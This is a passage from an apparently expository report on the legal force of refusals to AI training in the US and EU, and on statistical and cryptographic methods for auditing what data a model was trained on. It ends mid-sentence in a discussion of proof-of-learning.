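A data owner can sue a developer who ignores a refusal, or complain to a regulator. In the United States, however, a notice such as "no AI training" has little direct effect under ordinary copyright law. The developer needs permission unless training on the work is fair use, whether or not the owner has posted a notice.

US courts have disagreed about whether training is fair use, so some publishers have also relied on two sections of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. Section 1201 restricts getting past technical protection, and section 1202 restricts removing copyright information. In the European Union, by contrast, a notice restricting use can itself make copying unlawful.

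### When a refusal counts as a barrier

Section 1201, the anti-circumvention law that applied to DVD-copying tools such as DeCSS, forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. A measure meets this test if, in its ordinary operation, a visitor can reach the work only by applying information (such as a password), a process or a treatment, with the copyright owner's authority. Circumvention includes decrypting the work and bypassing or disabling the measure.

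Circumvention claims are attractive to publishers because they may succeed even if training is fair use. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held in 2010 that circumvention can be unlawful without copyright infringement. The case was about software that played *World of Warcraft* automatically.

Ziff Davis, which owns Mashable and CNET, tried to apply section 1201 to robots.txt. It mostly doesn't use paywalls, but it used robots.txt to tell OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, to stay away, and it alleged that GPTBot took its articles anyway. On 15 December 2025, the New York federal judge Sidney Stein dismissed this claim in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Stein, 2025). He compared robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign, which doesn't control access to a lawn. A crawler can disregard the file and needs no key or code to get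 past it. Stein added that disregarding an instruction isn't circumvention.

Ziff Davis then asked to add stronger allegations that OpenAI had encouraged websites to use robots.txt, found that obeying it hindered the company's work, and deliberately reconfigured GPTBot to ignore it. Stein refused three days after the first ruling. He wrote that even if the allegations were true, robots.txt stops a bot only when the bot's maker chooses to program it that way, and that it made no difference that reputable companies do so by default.

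A robots.txt file can be part of a barrier if other software enforces it. In a 2007 case that Ziff Davis cited, the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine would not show users the archived copies of a site because the site's robots.txt file disallowed it. The court treated the file as a technological measure in that situation, but warned against applying the finding to robots.txt in general.

Goldman points out in *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?* that the December rulings depend on the wording of section 1201, so robots.txt might still matter under trespass or computer access law. He adds that scrapers will cite the lawn comparison under those laws too. The October 2026 training token would presumably be no more enforceable than robots.txt under section 1201, since the token permits the crawler's visit and restricts only what happens later.

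### A barrier also needs the right owner

In July 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in California dismissed Google's copyright claims against SerpApi, even though Google had a system for blocking automated searches. SerpApi sends Google automated searches disguised as those of ordinary users and sells the results. *Court Dismisses Google's DMCA Claims Against SerpApi* (Southern, 2026) reports that blocking scrapers from public search results was not enough on its own. Most of the material in search results belongs to other people, and Google hadn't plausibly alleged that its system operated with those copyright owners' authority, according to Law360's *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now*.

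In August Google added licensing terms to its complaint (Southern, 2026, *Google Amends SerpApi Suit With Content Licensing Terms*), presumably to show that some owners had given this authority. The July ruling had ended the claim over ordinary search results for good, and the judge dismissed the rest on 9 November (Novaknown, 2026, *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time*). She gave Google 21 days to amend its complaint again (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*).

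Suits over the scraping of YouTube videos have gone better for the plaintiffs. Cases against Snap, Apple, ByteDance and Runway survived motions to dismiss between August and November 2026. YouTube lets anyone watch most videos but uses technical measures to stop people from saving the files. The plaintiffs accuse the companies of bypassing those measures to collect training data. When ruling on a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the allegations are true, so the companies can still win.

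Robots.txt is a sign rather than a barrier, because a crawler that ignores it still gets the article, whereas a program that ignores YouTube's measures should fail to get the file unless someone has built a way around them. The SerpApi case adds the requirement that the copyright owner must have authorized the barrier. A newspaper that pays a hosting company to block scrapers from its own articles should find it easier than Google did to show this authorization, but it would still have to explain why a barrier that lets every human reader through controls access to the articles.

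Section 1201 is also about the act of getting past the barrier, so it doesn't easily reach people who receive a copy later. Public video datasets often contain only links to YouTube, so each developer has to download the videos and deal with the barrier directly. Text datasets usually contain the text itself. If someone else got past a newspaper's paywall and put the articles in a dataset, a developer who downloads that dataset hasn't bypassed the paywall.

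### Removing the copyright notice

Section 1202 more closely addresses restrictions that don't travel with the data. It protects copyright management information (CMI), which includes a work's title, author, copyright notice and terms of use. A footer that reads "No AI training" could therefore reasonably count as CMI. A robots.txt rule fits less well, because the definition covers information conveyed with copies of the work, and a crawler fetches robots.txt separately.

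The law forbids people to intentionally remove copyright management information (CMI) without permission if they know or have reason to know that the removal will help or hide copyright infringement. It also forbids them to distribute copies that they know have had CMI removed without permission, if they know or have reason to know that this will help or hide infringement. Courts can award between $2,500 and $25,000 for each violation. If a developer unlawfully removed the notices from 100,000 articles, and a court counted each removal as one violation, the minimum award would be $250 million.

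Text extraction routinely discards headers and footers, along with any copyright notices in them, so the potential claims are enormous. Plaintiffs have argued both that developers removed the notices while preparing training data (the "input" theory) and that models remove them by reproducing works without them (the "output" theory).

*Doe v. GitHub*, from the Ninth Circuit, is the leading decision on the output theory. Several programmers had published code on GitHub under open-source licences, most of which require anyone who copies the code to keep the author's name and copyright notice. Copilot, a coding assistant trained on public GitHub code, sometimes reproduced their code almost word for word without the name or notice. The programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI.

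On 16 September 2026, Judge Eric Miller (2026), writing for a three-judge panel in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, upheld the dismissal of the section 1202 claim. The programmers were entitled to bring it, because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk that Copilot would copy their code. But the court held that Copilot creates a new work that never contained CMI, rather than removing CMI from an existing copy. By this reasoning, tearing the title page out of a book removes CMI, but typing out much the same book without a title page doesn't, even though the retyping may well infringe the copyright.

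The programmers also argued on appeal that the companies had removed the notices before training. The panel refused to consider this argument because the programmers hadn't properly raised it earlier. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *US District Court Decision in AI's Favor Worries Open-Source Developers*, quotes the court's explanation that the "complaint is not about training."

Technology companies and digital-rights campaigners both welcomed the decision. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) had opposed turning section 1202 into a new right of attribution, and Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, calls the result a big win for internet users and programmers. *Doe v. Github* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, warns that liability for every output resembling existing code would have greatly suppressed AI development, but acknowledges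 that a close resemblance can still be circumstantial evidence that someone removed CMI.

STM, an association of academic publishers, had supported the programmers in a brief with the Authors Guild and others that attacked the lower court's requirement that the output be identical to the original. STM considered this requirement contrary to the wording and purpose of the law, and was particularly worried about text, which is easy to alter slightly. Bersh (2026), however, argues in the *Stanford Law Review* that courts have applied section 1202's intent requirement so weakly that it hardly limits claims against language models, and should therefore hold developers liable only for outputs that match the training data exactly.

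Open-source organisations mostly stressed how much the Ninth Circuit had left undecided. Duane O'Brien of the Open Source Initiative told Vaughan-Nichols that the court hadn't ruled on whether the companies followed the programmers' licences. Two claims for breach of contract are still before the lower court. Karen Sandler of the Software Freedom Conservancy thought it was easy to read too much into the decision.

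### Does cleaning a dataset break the law?

The answer depends on the input theory, which is still unsettled. *Doe v. GitHub* makes that theory more important, because a plaintiff in the western states must now identify an existing copy that lost its notice, and that loss most likely happens when training data is cleaned.

Raw Story and AlterNet, two news publishers, sued OpenAI on this theory in February 2024. They alleged that it had stripped authors' names, titles and other details from their articles before training ChatGPT. A New York judge dismissed the case that November because the publishers hadn't shown a concrete injury. Another judge in the same court reached the opposite conclusion in a similar suit by The Intercept. Loeb & Loeb's *Intercept Media Inc v Open AI Inc* (2025) explains that the judge found the harm comparable to the kind that copyright has long recognised.

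Patton (2026), in *US Appeals Court Reopens News Outlets' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI*, reports that the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, revived the Raw Story case on 4 December 2026. The vote was 2–1. Faisal (2026), in *US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI*, notes that the ruling decides only that the publishers may sue, not whether OpenAI broke the law. It means that publishers do not have to show that ChatGPT repeated their articles to somebody before asking a court to decide whether removing notices is unlawful.

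Fair use may still defeat a section 1202 claim. In June 2025, the federal court for the Northern District of California rejected one in a suit by authors against Meta because it had already found that Meta's copying was fair use. Removing CMI is unlawful only if it helps or conceals an infringement, and the court reasoned that there was no infringement to conceal. If other courts agree, section 1202 adds little in the cases where publishers most want an alternative to ordinary copyright.

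Proving intent is another obstacle. A curator who runs extraction software on billions of pages usually wants to remove menus and repeated text, and the copyright notices disappear with them. A developer can fairly say that nobody meant to conceal anything. A publisher could answer that the developer knew what was in the footers and chose software that discarded them. Internal messages about why the team chose the software might settle the question, but a publisher normally sees them only if the case reaches court-ordered disclosure.

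Several other cases could clarify the law. Music publishers are suing Anthropic over 499 song lyrics. Anthropic cited the GitHub decision one day after it came out as a reason to reject the publishers' DMCA claim, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026). Both sides had asked the judge to rule without a trial, and a hearing was set for 21 October. In another case, a judge dismissed a 3D artist's suit over notices removed from art used to train Meta's AI but let the artist try again, as Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now* reports.

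People who share datasets may also be liable for distributing works stripped of CMI. In the Ziff Davis case, Stein allowed the claims about removing CMI and distributing articles without it to continue. Part of the distribution claim concerns a sample of training data that OpenAI published on GitHub under a licence that let anyone copy and sell it. The sample allegedly contained the full text of hundreds of Ziff Davis articles without CMI. A curator who uploads a cleaned web crawl containing stripped articles has clearly distributed them, while a company that only trains on them privately may not have. The curator would still be liable only if the other requirements were met, including knowledge that someone had removed the notices.

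### Where a signal has legal force

In the EU, copying a work to train a model generally requires permission or an exception to copyright. The 2019 Copyright Directive has two exceptions for text and data mining. Article 3 covers research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, and rightholders can't opt out of it. Article 4 covers everyone else, but only if the rightholder has not expressly reserved the use "in an appropriate manner". For public web content, the reservation must be machine-readable. Someone who ignores a valid reservation loses the exception, so an ordinary line of text can have a legal effect in the EU that US courts have denied to robots.txt under section 1201.

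Courts are still working out what "machine-readable" means. In 2021 LAION, a German non-profit that publishes datasets of image links and captions, downloaded a picture by the photographer Robert Kneschke, who later sued. The stock-photo website hosting the picture prohibited automated downloading in its terms, which were written in ordinary English. A Hamburg court ruled for LAION in September 2024 under the research exception, but suggested that ordinary sentences might count as machine-readable now that AI can interpret them. The appeal court also ruled for LAION on 10 December 2025. It considered the general exception as well, and found Kneschke hadn't shown that software could have acted on such a sentence in 2021.

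A publisher who wants to refuse training in Europe should therefore use a format that crawlers already read. A reservation that software can interpret today may not have been machine-readable when the developer made the copy. Settling such a dispute requires knowing when the crawler fetched the page and what reservation, if any, the site carried that day.

The EU exception has limits even when a developer finds no reservation. In November 2025, the Munich court ruled against OpenAI, holding that the exception doesn't cover song lyrics memorised in a model's weights. The judgment is under appeal.

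The law is less clear when the same work is on several sites. Suppose the newspaper reserves the use of its ferry article on its own website, but the tourist board's reprint has no reservation. Article 4 refers to rightholders reserving the use of their works, not of the copies at one address, so the newspaper could argue that its reservation covers both copies. A developer would answer that a reservation isn't machine-readable in any useful sense if nothing near the copy indicates it. Both arguments seem reasonable to me, and the answer matters a great deal for datasets made from other people's crawls.

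The AI Act adds duties for companies that provide general-purpose models in the EU, wherever the training took place. Article 53 requires them to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including by using state-of-the-art technology to identify and respect reservations of rights. They must also publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content. Unlike some other duties in the Act, both apply to open-source models. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's power to fine providers began a year later. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

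The Commission's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Signatories promise that their crawlers will follow robots.txt and other widely adopted machine-readable signals, and won't circumvent paywalls or similar measures. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, while Meta refused.

The promise about signals, which is the most detailed commitment, covers only crawling by the signatory or on its behalf. Under an earlier draft, companies would also have committed to making reasonable efforts to find out whether third-party datasets came from crawlers that obeyed robots.txt, but the final version left this out. The duty in the AI Act itself isn't limited to a company's own crawler, so a developer who buys a dataset can't safely assume that the seller's failures don't matter.

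### What developers have to disclose

The Commission's template for the EU training summary requires a provider to name the large public datasets it used and describe its crawlers. The provider must also list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content scraped from them, with a lower requirement for small companies. A large newspaper may find its domain on the list, but a regional paper probably won't. Neither will learn from the summary which articles the provider used or whether it checked for a reservation.

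California's disclosure law, AB 2013, has applied since 1 January 2026. A developer that offers a generative AI system to Californians must publish a high-level summary of the training datasets if it released or substantially modified the system since the start of 2022. The summary must cover, among other things:

- the sources or owners of the datasets
- the general number and types of data points
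- whether the data includes copyrighted works or personal information
- whether the developer bought or licensed the data
- how the developer cleaned or modified it
- when the data was collected and first used.

The law doesn't require a list of individual works. An answer such as "Publicly available web data collected since 2019, some of it under copyright" could satisfy several of the questions without helping anyone find out whether a particular article was used. The law also contains no penalties, so enforcement would have to rely on other laws, most likely California's general law against unfair business practices.

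xAI sued California over AB 2013 at the end of December 2025, arguing that the law forces developers to give away trade secrets and violates their freedom of speech. The trade secret argument has some merit, because a good mixture of data takes a lot of work to find and competitors would like to see it. But it applies more to publishing exact proportions than to naming sources. Developers could also disclose the details confidentially to a regulator or court expert and give the public a summary.

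These summaries are most useful as a starting point for finding evidence. If a summary names a public dataset, a publisher can search that dataset for its own articles and may find enough evidence to sue. If the summary names only a broad category, the publisher has to rely on other evidence, such as statistical tests on the model.

### Contracts

When the owner supplies the data directly, a contract is usually the simplest legal route, because a court can enforce its terms without deciding whether the model's weights contain a copy of the data.

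The difficulty is showing that the developer agreed to the terms. A company that creates an account and clicks "I accept" has clearly agreed, but one whose crawler downloads a public page with a link to the terms at the bottom may not have. In January 2024 a federal judge in California ruled against Meta in its suit against Bright Data, a scraping company, because Facebook's and Instagram's terms didn't prohibit collecting public data while logged out. A login page is therefore useful both as a technical barrier and as a record that someone accepted the terms.

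Federal copyright law can also override claims under state law. Ziff Davis argued that OpenAI had unjustly enriched itself by training on its articles, but Stein dismissed this claim because it was equivalent to a copyright claim. Contract claims are more likely to survive when they enforce a promise that goes beyond copyright, but they can be overridden too. In May 2024 another California judge dismissed contract claims by X, formerly Twitter, against Bright Data. X wanted to control the copying of posts that belonged to its users, and the judge held that this conflicted with the copyright system. Google had much the same problem in the SerpApi case, where the material it was trying to restrict mostly belonged to other people.

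A contract binds only those who agreed to it. If a research team passes on a hospital's patient records in breach of its contract, the hospital can sue the team, but usually not the company that receives the records. The hospital can reduce the risk by requiring the team to impose the same terms on every recipient.

### Orders to delete a model

Regulators can sometimes extend a restriction to everything made from the data, which no licence reliably does. The FTC, a US regulator, did this in its case against Everalbum, which ran the photo-storage app Ever.

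The FTC alleged that Everalbum had promised to delete the photos of users who deactivated their accounts, but kept them indefinitely. The company had also used some customers' photos to develop facial-recognition technology. Under a settlement the FTC announced in January 2021 and finalised that May, Everalbum had to delete the photos and videos of deactivated users, the numerical descriptions of faces it had made without consent, and any models or algorithms it had developed even partly with users' photos or videos.

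Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement. In effect it applies the union rule to the model, and it avoids the problem of unlearning, because the FTC only needed to know that the company had used the data to build the model.

The main objection to ordering a model deleted is that the penalty can be too severe. Deleting a face-recognition model built largely on misused photos seems proportionate, but deleting a leading language model because of a few wrongly obtained records would destroy a great deal of unrelated work. A regulator would probably prefer a fine or a promise to exclude the data from the next model. Supporters can reply that a company that keeps the model keeps the benefit of breaking the rules, and that even the possibility of deletion gives developers a strong reason to record where their data came from. A developer with good records might also persuade a regulator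 that only one fine-tuned version used the data, so the earlier versions can stay.

An order binds the company, and usually people acting with it, but not a stranger who downloaded the weights beforehand.

### Which protection helps with which claim

These legal routes differ most in what they offer against a developer who got the data from somebody else.

| Route | What the owner mainly needs | If the developer got a copy from someone else |
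|---|---|---|
| Section 1201 | A technical barrier with the owner's authority | Little help, unless the developer also got past the barrier |
| Section 1202 | Evidence that someone removed a notice from a copy | Possible if the developer removed it, or knowingly distributed stripped copies |
| EU opt-out | A machine-readable refusal | Possible, but unsettled when the copy came from another site |
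| Contract | Evidence that the developer agreed | Usually no claim against the developer |
| Disclosure laws | No action before training | May reveal the dataset, but rarely the article |
| Deletion order | A regulator with evidence of misuse | Depends on whether the developer itself broke the law |

For the regional newspaper, a line in robots.txt is worth adding mainly because of European law. To have a realistic claim under section 1201, the newspaper would need a login or paywall, which would drive readers away. Neither the robots.txt line nor the login or paywall would do much about the tourist board's reprint. A claim under section 1202 would require evidence of what the page looked like when the crawler arrived and which step discarded the footer, and probably only the developer or curator has records of that.

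Good records can also make a signal or a barrier unnecessary. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a suit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had ruled that training on books was fair use, but that downloading pirated copies to build a permanent library was not. The settlement covered about 480,000 books. The authors didn't have to prove what Claude had learned from any book, because their claim depended on which files the company had downloaded.

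## What can an audit establish about the data a model learned from?

The writers who settled with Anthropic could point to the files the company had downloaded, so they did not need to test the model. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026) points out that even the judge's earlier ruling in that case, that training on books was fair use, relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions.

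Most data owners have no such documents. An auditor working for the newspaper with the ferry article could test the model from outside, check the developer's records or, for the few models with published training data, search that data directly.

### Five different claims

When people say that a developer "used" an article, they may mean several things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
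|---|---|
| The developer collected the article | A download log, or a copy in the developer's files |
| The article was in the training set | The final list of training documents, or a reliable test of the model |
| The article influenced the model | A comparison with a model trained in the same way without the article |
| The use broke a restriction | The terms that applied at the time, and the law or contract that made them binding |
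| The developer did not use the article at all | A complete record of the training data, and a search of it for copies |

A developer may collect an article and never train on it. Olmo's developers filtered their documents, removed duplicates, and kept fewer than 4% of what they started with. Even an article in the training set may have had almost no effect on the model.

No test of a model can show whether its developer had permission to use the training data, because a licensed article and a scraped one leave the same trace in the model. A licence also doesn't show where all the data came from. Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans (2026) point out in *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* that recent deals between record companies and AI music companies settle matters between the parties but don't establish the full origin of the training data.

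The claim that a developer did not use an article is the hardest to support. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) describes a test for whether a developer fine-tuned a model on a particular dataset. The test initially assumes that the developer did not. A strong result lets the auditor reject that assumption, but a weak result does not show that it is true.

### Testing for a single document

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether given data was in a model's training set. The simplest version uses the model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. For a text of T tokens,

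loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t | all earlier tokens).

A model usually predicts a text slightly better after training on it, so an auditor guesses that a text was in the training set if the model's loss on it is below some threshold.

The weakness of this test is that some texts, such as a standard weather report, are easy for any model to predict. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) describes the usual correction, subtracting the loss of a reference model. Ideally the reference model is very similar to the audited model but hasn't trained on the text, so most of the difference in loss comes from training on it. Other tests give the model the beginning of a document and compare its continuations with the real ending.

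Researchers often summarise a test's accuracy by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen text from outside the training set. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. To support an accusation, a more useful measure is the share of training texts the test detects when it wrongly flags only 1% of texts from outside the training set.

Several early tests for whether a model had trained on a given text seemed much more accurate than they were. Researchers had evaluated them on WikiMIA, a collection whose training texts came from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and whose other texts came from pages about events in 2023 or later. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) separated the two groups without using the language model. At a 5% false positive rate, a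 program that only looked for dates found 52.3% of the training texts and one that looked at word choice found 94.7%, compared with 43.2% for the best published test. Similar programs, which also did not use the model, beat the published results on all eight collections that Das and colleagues examined.

In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) checked this another way, by replacing WikiMIA's older pages with Wikipedia text that the developers had held back from training. A leading test still gave an AUC of 0.7, because it classified the held-back text as training data. When both sets of text came from the same period, its AUC was close to 0.5.

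Later experiments controlled for these differences. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on random subsets of web text, so they could measure how each text's loss depended on whether a model had trained on it. Even with 128 reference models for each test, the AUC stayed below 0.7 under normal training conditions, at 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest. When they trained a small model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744.

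Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues ran the best-controlled experiment so far in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (October 2026). They repeated a late training stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute, after inserting extra documents into the training data. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, matched by source, length and difficulty, and inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random. Their reference was the Allen Institute's own model, which had trained on the same data without the insertions.

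The main results cover 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model. Training on a document once raised the probability of each of its tokens by about 2% on average. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs, so the effect is real, but it varies so much between documents that it rarely shows whether a particular document was used in training. The AUC was 0.767, and at a 1% false positive rate the planned test detected only 3.8% of the inserted documents. An improved version detected 8.8%. A real auditor wouldn't have such a good reference model, and without any reference model no test detected more than 1.6%.

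Detection was much easier when the model had trained on a document several times. For arXiv papers, the detection rate rose from 6% after one exposure to 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight. These figures are rough because most of these exposure levels had only about 100 pairs. Detection also varied with the type of text. When the auditor set a separate threshold for each source, the test detected 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange but only 5.5% of arXiv papers.

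Further training weakened the evidence. For documents inserted early in the stage, at most 21% of the peak effect remained at the end. The fine-tuning that turned the model into a chatbot weakened the evidence less, leaving 89% of the average effect.

The experiment also showed how an audit could wrongly accuse a developer. Most of the inserted documents were arXiv papers, and training on them also raised the probability the model assigned to arXiv papers that were not in its training data. This increase was nearly twice the extra increase from training on a particular paper. An auditor who compared the ferry article with unrelated text could easily mistake training on other local news for training on that article.

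Larger models don't seem to solve the problem. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tried 18 tests on models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using texts matched as far as possible for quality, date and vocabulary. The best average AUC was 0.68. Scores improved up to 13 billion parameters and then levelled off. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the two groups of texts, the AUC of some tests changed by as much as 0.42, which could make a useless test look excellent.

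Fine-tuning data can be much easier to detect. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports a test that detected 66.3% of the training texts at a 1% false positive rate when the old GPT-2 model was fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. At a stricter rate of 0.1%, the test detected 14.0%. Ertan and colleagues found that a developer can make such tests less reliable by rewording the text before training.

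### What a 1% false positive rate means

Suppose a publisher tests 10,000 works, 500 of which the developer trained on. The test detects 40% of those 500 and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The detection rate is optimistic for works that a model was trained on only once, but close to what Banaei and colleagues found for papers that a model was trained on four times.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
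|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Not used | 95 | 9,405 | 9,500 |
| Total | 295 | 9,705 | 10,000 |

Only 200 of the 295 alarms are correct, so a publisher who accused the developer of using all 295 works would be wrong about nearly a third of them, even though the false positive rate is 1%.

The 9,705 works without an alarm include 300 that the developer used. For each of these 9,705 works, the probability of use has fallen only from 5% to about 3.1%, so a negative result is weak evidence that the developer didn't use the work.

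In general, if the developer used a share u of the works, and the test has detection rate d and false positive rate f, the share of alarms that are right is

ud / (ud + (1 − u)f).

At the 3.8% detection rate from the OLMo 2 experiment, the audit would produce 19 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so only 17% of alarms would be correct. That share would be about the same at the original 40% detection rate if the developer had used 50 works instead of 500. The publisher usually doesn't know u, since finding it out is part of the reason for the audit.

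An auditor can instead choose the threshold so that, on average, no more than 5% of the flagged works are false accusations. Banaei and colleagues tried this with their planned test, which flagged none of the inserted documents, even when they made up half of the candidates. The improved version flagged 54 of the 4,832.

Scores like these may still help a publisher decide which works to investigate. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for fake-image detectors, whose scores can be good enough for choosing what to review but "far too weak for a public accusation".

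### Testing a whole collection

Weak evidence from individual documents can add up. Dataset inference tests whether a developer trained on a collection, without trying to say which documents it used. In the version by Maini and colleagues, the test works as follows:

1. The owner supplies published works that the developer may have used, and similar works that nobody has published, such as drafts.
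2. The auditor runs many membership tests on half of each group and learns which combination of scores best separates them.
3. The auditor applies that combination to the other halves and calculates how likely the difference between them would be by chance.

Maini and colleagues tried this on the Pythia models, whose developers published both the training data and a held-back portion. About 1,000 passages were enough to get a p-value (the probability of such a difference arising by chance) below 0.1 for every part of the training data. When they compared two sets of held-back text, the p-value was always above 0.5. A court would probably want a stricter cutoff than 0.1, which would wrongly implicate up to one innocent developer in ten. A stricter cutoff requires more text.

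Banaei and colleagues needed far fewer documents under almost ideal conditions. With 13 matched pairs, they had an 80% chance of detecting the training at a cutoff of 0.05. When they used an earlier public version of the model as the reference, which a real auditor might have, they needed 87 pairs. A newspaper with thousands of articles is therefore much better able to detect training than someone who wrote only one. But a positive result would show only that the developer had trained on some of the newspaper's articles, which might not include the ferry article.

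Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) raise the main objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. They argue that nobody can calculate the false positive rate for a commercial model, because the auditor would have to know how the model would behave if the developer hadn't trained it on the works, and outsiders can't retrain it to find out. Unpublished drafts make a poor comparison group because they are less polished than the final text.

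Publishing a work also changes what other people write. Zhang, Das and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling had chosen her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia and fan pages, but not on the books, would still assign "Harry Potter" a much higher probability than "Leo Osborne". An auditor who tested the model by comparing the published book with a "Leo Osborne" version would wrongly conclude that the developer had trained on the book.

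*A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) gives mathematical guarantees under certain conditions. The method divides each document into passages and combines their scores, since the evidence that a model trained on the document may be concentrated in a few of them. It can test one document, test a collection, or list documents suspected of being in the training data while limiting the expected share listed wrongly.

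The guarantees require the auditor to have documents known to be unused that are statistically interchangeable with the suspect documents the developer didn't use. The auditor also needs a small set of documents, perhaps from the developer, for which it is already known whether they were used in training. One of the paper's four test collections doesn't clearly meet the first condition, because it treats books published by 2021 as training data and books from 2023 as unused, the same kind of date difference that misled earlier researchers. The other three compare training documents with withheld ones from the same source, which is much safer. In a real dispute, the two sides would probably argue about whether the comparison documents were similar enough, rather than about the mathematics.

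### Planted text and marked data

An owner can avoid most of this argument by adding something random to a work before publishing it. Suppose a newspaper writes down 1,000 random codes, picks one by lot and puts it in an article. Later, an auditor measures how probable the suspect model finds each code. If the published code ranks among the top k of N codes, Zhang, Das and colleagues show that

false positive rate ≤ k/N.

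If the code is in the top 10, the chance of a false accusation is at most 1%. Nobody has to retrain the model, because the other 990 codes or more show how it treats codes it hasn't seen. The code must be meaningless, so that nobody else repeats it. (The canary strings that tell developers to exclude a document work the other way, since everybody has to know them.)

The model also has to memorize the code. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024) tested this by adding made-up passages, called copyright traps, to books and training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on them from scratch. Even when long passages appeared 1,000 times in a book, the AUC was only 0.75. Few authors would want that many copies of a meaningless passage in their book, and a filter for repeated text could remove them.

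Other researchers have tried to make planted text harder to remove. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) describes "fuzzy" traps, which vary the passage slightly each time. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) uses invented facts written in ordinary language, so they resemble normal training text. An auditor can ask a chatbot about these facts without needing its token probabilities. But a newspaper can hardly publish invented facts, and if it hides them in the page's code, text extraction may discard them.

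A data owner can spread the evidence over the whole text by having a language model reword it with the same kind of green-list watermark that can reveal training on another model's outputs. Researchers call the marked data radioactive if training on it leaves a detectable trace. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) formally defines a dataset as α-radioactive for a test if the test can reject the hypothesis "the model was not trained on this data" with a p-value below α. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* describes one watermarking scheme, WaterMax, as not radioactive.

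*Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) explains that the strength of the trace depends on the watermark's strength, the model's size and the share of marked text in the training data. According to Zhang, Das and colleagues, a test can work when as little as 5% of the training text is marked. That share is realistic for fine-tuning on a small dataset, but in a training set of one trillion tokens it would be 50 billion tokens, or 50 million articles of 1,000 tokens each. Most publishers would also object to software rewording their articles, and neither method helps with works that are already online.

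An auditor doesn't need a planted mark if a model reproduces a long, distinctive passage word for word. Zhang, Das and colleagues also consider this sound evidence, because a model would almost never produce such a passage by chance. It shows that some copy was in the training data, but not which one. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes more generally that near-duplicates make it less clear what counts as being in the training set. If the developer had trained only on the tourist board's reprint, a test of the newspaper's ferry article could still be positive.

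### Checking the developer's records

Records could show which copy the developer used, and the developer can make them checkable without publishing the data. The developer computes a hash of every document, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash is left. Publishing that last hash before training commits the developer to that list of documents, because a change to any document would change the hash.

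To prove that an article is on the list, the developer reveals only the hashes needed to compute the published hash from the article. For the 9.7 billion documents in Olmo's collection after duplicate removal, this would take 34 hashes, or about one kilobyte. Proving that an article is absent is less useful. A developer can sort the hashes and show that the article's hash is missing, but a copy with one different comma has a completely different hash and could still be on the list.

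The commitment also doesn't show that the developer trained on the listed data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reviews several ways to link the listed data to the training. In proof-of-learning, the developer keeps evidence of the training process, such as saved versions of the model and a log of the data used between them. An auditor can repeat some of the steps and check that they lead from one saved version to the next. Related protocols are meant to show that particular records must have been in the training data, even if the developer can't share the dataset.

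Repeating only a sample of the steps saves money but can miss a small violation. Suppose a developer secretly uses forbidden data in 10 of 100,000 steps, and the auditor repeats a random 1% of all steps. The probability of catching at least one is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096,

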